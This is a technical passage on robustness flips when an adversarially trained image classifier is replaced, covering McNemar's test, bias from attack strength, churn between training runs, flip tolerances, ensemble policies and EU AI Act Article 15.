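M5 lost robustness on 126 pictures and gained it on 144. Is that a real improvement? The other 1,730 pictures had the same outcome under both models, so they say nothing about which is better. If the models were equally robust overall, each of the 270 changed pictures would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a coin toss. McNemar's test compares the difference with what coin tosses would produce:

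$$z = \frac{\text{gained}-\text{lost}}{\sqrt{\text{gained}+\text{lost}}} = \frac{144-126}{\sqrt{270}} \approx 1.1$$

A gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 27% of the time. The usual threshold is 5%, which corresponds to a z of 1.96. The data are consistent with a change in robust accuracy between −0.7 and +2.5 points. At the same rates, the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images would give a z of about 2.4, and the gain would be statistically significant.

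M7, the most robust of the seven networks, makes a useful comparison as a rival candidate to replace M3:

| | M3 replaced by M5 | M3 replaced by M7 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 14.66% → 12.89% | 14.66% → 10.31% |
| Ordinary negative flips | 3.34% | 1.66% |
| Robust error | 41.55% → 40.65% | 41.55% → 36.70% |
| Pictures that lost robustness | 126 | 83 |
| Pictures that gained robustness | 144 | 180 |
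| z for the change in robustness | 1.1 | 6.0 |

The gain from M7 is beyond reasonable doubt, and it still comes with 83 losses.

M5's failures on the 126 pictures are certain, even though its average gain is in doubt, because the attack found a change to each picture that fools M5. It remains uncertain whether M3 was really robust on those pictures. The test also covers only these two trained networks, so it can't be used to predict how another training run of M5's recipe would turn out.

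### How the attack biases flip counts

A weak attack can both add false flips and hide real ones. A rough calculation shows which effect is larger.

Suppose that F pictures are true robustness flips and that both models are vulnerable on another V. Let the attack miss a share m_old of the old model's vulnerable pictures and a share m_new of the new model's, independently of each other. The tester will then count, on average,

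$$(1-m_{\text{new}})\,(F + m_{\text{old}}V)$$

Treating the figures for M3 and M5 as exact gives an F of 126 and a V of 687. If the attack misses 5% of the vulnerable pictures for both models, the flip count rises to about 152. If it misses 5% only for the old model, the count is 160, and if only for the new one, 120. False flips outnumber missed flips when the attack errs on both models because so many pictures are vulnerable under both. The real bias is probably smaller, since an attack is likely to miss the same difficult pictures for both models, and a picture missed for both adds no flip.

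Gradient masking can cause far larger errors in measured robustness. Li and colleagues compared two TRADES runs on CIFAR-100, and the one that looked 4.3 points more robust under PGD was 9.9 points less robust under AutoAttack. Replacing the other network with this one would look like an improvement under PGD but cause robustness flips on at least 9.9% of the images.

Angioni and colleagues argue that state-of-the-art attacks can measure robustness flips reliably, but nobody knows how much their flip counts would change under a stronger attack. A careful tester would run the full AutoAttack on both models, try each model's adversarial examples on the other, and add steps and random restarts until the counts stop changing. If the new model is attacked more thoroughly than the old one was at its release, some of the flips will come from the stronger attack rather than from the update.

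### How much changes when nothing changes

Retraining with the same data and design also causes flips, as it did with the two copies of ResNet-152. *Prediction churn* is the share of inputs on which two models give different answers. It includes corrections and changes from one wrong answer to another as well as negative flips, so it is larger than the negative flip rate.

Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained each of several networks ten times and compared the runs:

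| Dataset | Accuracy | Churn between runs | Negative flips between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.97% | 5.72% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.26% | 26.77% | 8.4% |
| ImageNet | 76.00% | 15.22% | 4.5% |

(The last column follows from their figures for how often a second run changes a correct answer.)

On CIFAR-100, more than a quarter of the predictions change between training runs, although accuracy varies by only about 0.2 points. The randomness comes from the starting weights, the order of the training images, and their random cropping and flipping. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also trained a smaller CIFAR-10 network with all of these held fixed. The runs were identical on CPUs, but on GPUs, which do arithmetic in a slightly unpredictable order, the weights diverged within 100 training steps and the finished networks disagreed on 3.7% of the images.

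No published study appears to have done the same for robustness flips, by training a robust network twice with one recipe and counting the pictures on which only one of the two resists attack. The nearest evidence is indirect and mixed. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) reports that networks with different starting weights had similar overall robustness, but that the same attack found their adversarial examples in different places around a picture. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) compared two adversarially trained networks of different designs and found that they largely agreed on which of 500 training pictures were hardest under attack, with a rank correlation of 0.78, which means they put about 89% of all pairs of pictures in the same order.

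In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seed, then tried to prove each one robust on 100 test pictures. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.007, they could prove robustness for an average of 54.3% of the pictures per network, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, while accuracy varied by less than a tenth of a point. The highest and lowest shares of pictures proven robust were 83 points apart, so replacing the best network with the worst would lose the proof for at least 83 pictures.

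However, these networks had no adversarial training, and the perturbation budget was a small fraction of the usual one for MNIST. A missing proof can also mean that the verifier reached its five-minute limit. Wang and colleagues saw a variation of about 0.15 points over five runs with generated pictures, which suggests that adversarially trained networks are much steadier on average, but results for individual pictures may still vary.

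If developers train several copies of a model and release the one that scores best, its advantage may not carry over to new pictures. Le and Cao tested this by splitting their test pictures in half. On MNIST, a network that did well on one half almost always did well on the other. On photographs of frost on Mars, the correlation between the halves was as low as 0.31 at one budget, so much of a network's advantage on one half disappeared on the other.

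### Why zero flips is the wrong limit

If rerunning an unchanged training recipe causes 2.5% negative flips, a rule that allows none would reject nearly every update that involves retraining. It would also preserve some answers not worth keeping, such as those that match a wrong label or count as "robust" on a picture that the attack has turned into something else. Angioni and colleagues note that zero negative flips is the ideal, but that allowing a few reduces test error more, because the training examples are limited and noisy and the model family is imperfect.

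Even if a test finds no flips in 300 pictures, the true rate could still be 1%. Requiring zero flips makes more sense for a short list of inputs that must never fail, such as attacks that have already caused harm. For all other inputs, the developer needs a tolerance, and there are several ways to choose one.

Retraining with the old recipe gives a baseline. If the candidate causes no more flips than the retrained model, the new design or data has added no instability. Yan and colleagues' relative flip rate, which adjusts for differences in error rate between models, is about 43% for the CIFAR-10 reruns and 24% for the ImageNet reruns. It is 27% for the robustness flips from M3 to M5, so those flips may be little more than the ordinary randomness of training. A proper baseline for them would come from rerunning M3's adversarial training.

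The baseline shows what is normal, but a normal number of new failures may still be too many. A tolerance based on harm weighs the pictures an update breaks against those it fixes. M5 fixes 144 pictures and breaks 126, so on robustness alone it is worth releasing only if a new failure is less than 1.14 times as harmful as an old failure left unfixed. M7 fixes 180 and breaks 83, which raises the limit to 2.17. People who rely on the old model's correct answers may well consider a new failure more than 1.14 times as harmful as an old one.

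The limit should apply to the highest flip rate that is plausible given sampling error. To show with 95% confidence that the true flip rate is below 5%, a test on 2,000 pictures can find at most 83 flips. M7 passes with no flips to spare, and M5 fails. The developer has to set the limit before seeing the results, or they will adjust it to fit the candidate's result.

### What to do with a candidate that fails

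Rejecting M5 takes no engineering work, but keeping M3 means giving up M5's corrections on 144 attacked pictures and about 5% of clean ones. Yan and colleagues observe that operators seldom update deployed networks, despite steady improvements in research, because a changed classifier can break the system around it. Rejection is easiest to defend when a better candidate exists, as M7 does here. Keeping an old malware detector becomes riskier every month as new threats appear.

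The best-tested remedy for ordinary flips is retraining with a penalty for departing from the old model's predictions. *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2021) showed that distilling from the old model is equivalent to training under an explicit limit on churn. Churn includes corrections as well as new mistakes, which helps explain why distillation also suppresses improvements.

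An update can sometimes make fewer new errors without losing accuracy. Krisiloff's retrained malware detector made 246 new errors. When he kept the old detector's 1,000 decision trees and added 100 trees trained with its past mistakes included, the number fell to 113, and accuracy was 99.34% instead of 99.33%. The added trees also fixed 84% of the mistakes they had trained on. In another version, he gave less weight to files that the old detector had misclassified, which cut new errors from 0.12% to 0.09% of the files and raised accuracy to 99.38%. He suggests that some of those files had wrong labels. The evidence is much weaker for robustness flips. In the update from M3 to M5, robustness-congruent training reduced them only from 126 to 120, although it also lowered clean error from 12.89% to 11.25%.

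Developers can also reduce churn during training. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained two copies of a network side by side, penalized differences between their predictions, rewarded confident predictions and kept one copy. Churn between separate runs of this procedure was 17.09% on CIFAR-100, down from 26.77%, and accuracy rose by about three points. Training took twice as much computation, but prediction took no more than before. They didn't test robustness.

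The remaining options keep the old model running. Here the flip counts show what is possible. Both M3 and M5 resist the attack on 1,043 pictures, exactly one of them does on 270, and neither does on 687. Against an attacker who knows both models and can try repeatedly, the outcomes are:

| Policy | Pictures on which an attack can succeed |
|---|---|
| Keep M3 | 831 |
| Replace it with M5 | 813 |
| Pick one of the two at random for each request | 957 |
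| Use the more robust model for each picture | 687 |
| Answer only when both models agree | At most 687 |

Choosing between the models at random is worse than using either one alone, because the attacker can resubmit a picture until the vulnerable model handles it. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) recommends rotating among equally accurate models so that no single adversarial example works on all of them. Rotation may stop an attacker who gets only one attempt. The paper also suggests switching models after detecting an attack, but M3 resists attack on only 126 of the 813 pictures where M5 fails, so switching back to M3 would protect about 15% of those pictures against a new attack.

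Using the better model for each picture requires a rule for choosing it. Yan and colleagues found that pictures with negative flips tend to have high uncertainty, but so do many other pictures. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) reports that disagreement between a model and one extra trained copy was a better predictor of which answers would flip than a single model's uncertainty, on all eight chemistry datasets. Neither study involved an attacker, who could alter a picture to send it to the weaker model. The figure of 687 is therefore a best case that a real rule is unlikely to reach.

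Requiring both models to agree makes attacks harder, since one altered picture has to fool both into the same wrong answer. But the system gives no answer when they disagree. M3 and M5 disagree on at least 8.45% of clean pictures, and a person or another system has to handle those. An attacker can also cause disagreements on purpose to overload whoever handles them. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* describes a simpler method for answering questions about images. It uses a single answering model that can decline to answer, with a threshold chosen on separate data to limit how many correct answers are lost.

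Malware detection allows a simpler rule: block a file if either the old or the new detector flags it. The pair still catches every malicious program that the old detector caught, and if the old detector caught every altered form of a program, the pair does too. However, users get the false alarms of both detectors, and every file needs two scans. If the company keeps a detector from every update, the false alarms and scans keep increasing, so it eventually has to retire old detectors and accept missing some malware that they caught.

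Yan and colleagues' 16-network groups and the MixedNUTS mixtures also combine models, which takes extra computation, but neither set of results includes robustness flips.

The sensible decision is to skip M5 and replace M3 with M7. If M5 were the only candidate, it would suit a photo-sorting service, where the clear gain in clean accuracy matters most. A content filter under constant attack would do better to keep M3 or require M3 and M5 to agree, depending on how many pictures its staff can check by hand.

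### What official texts require

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology warns in its 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning that systems optimised only for accuracy tend to be less robust, and that each organisation may have to decide which to prioritise. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance and sets no limit on errors on either clean or adversarial inputs.

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its Article 15 doesn't apply yet. It will require developers to design high-risk AI systems that reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Developers will also have to declare the system's accuracy in its instructions. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page uses "robustness" and "cybersecurity" differently from machine-learning researchers. It lists adversarial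 examples under cybersecurity and describes resilience to errors and faults separately, so a developer who looks only under "robustness" could miss the relevant duty.

An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed these rules. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Developers who follow an official harmonised standard will be presumed to comply. As of October 2026, European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists only one such standard for high-risk systems as published, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

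Article 15 gives no number for any of these properties and doesn't mention flips. The European Commission's *Recital 74* ties the appropriate level to the system's purpose and the state of the art, and *Article 15*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that the Commission should encourage benchmarks for measuring it. "Consistently" could mean that the average stays steady or that an update doesn't break what used to work. Until a standard or a court settles which, a developer who replaces M3 with M5 would be wise to record the 126 losses and the reasons for accepting them.
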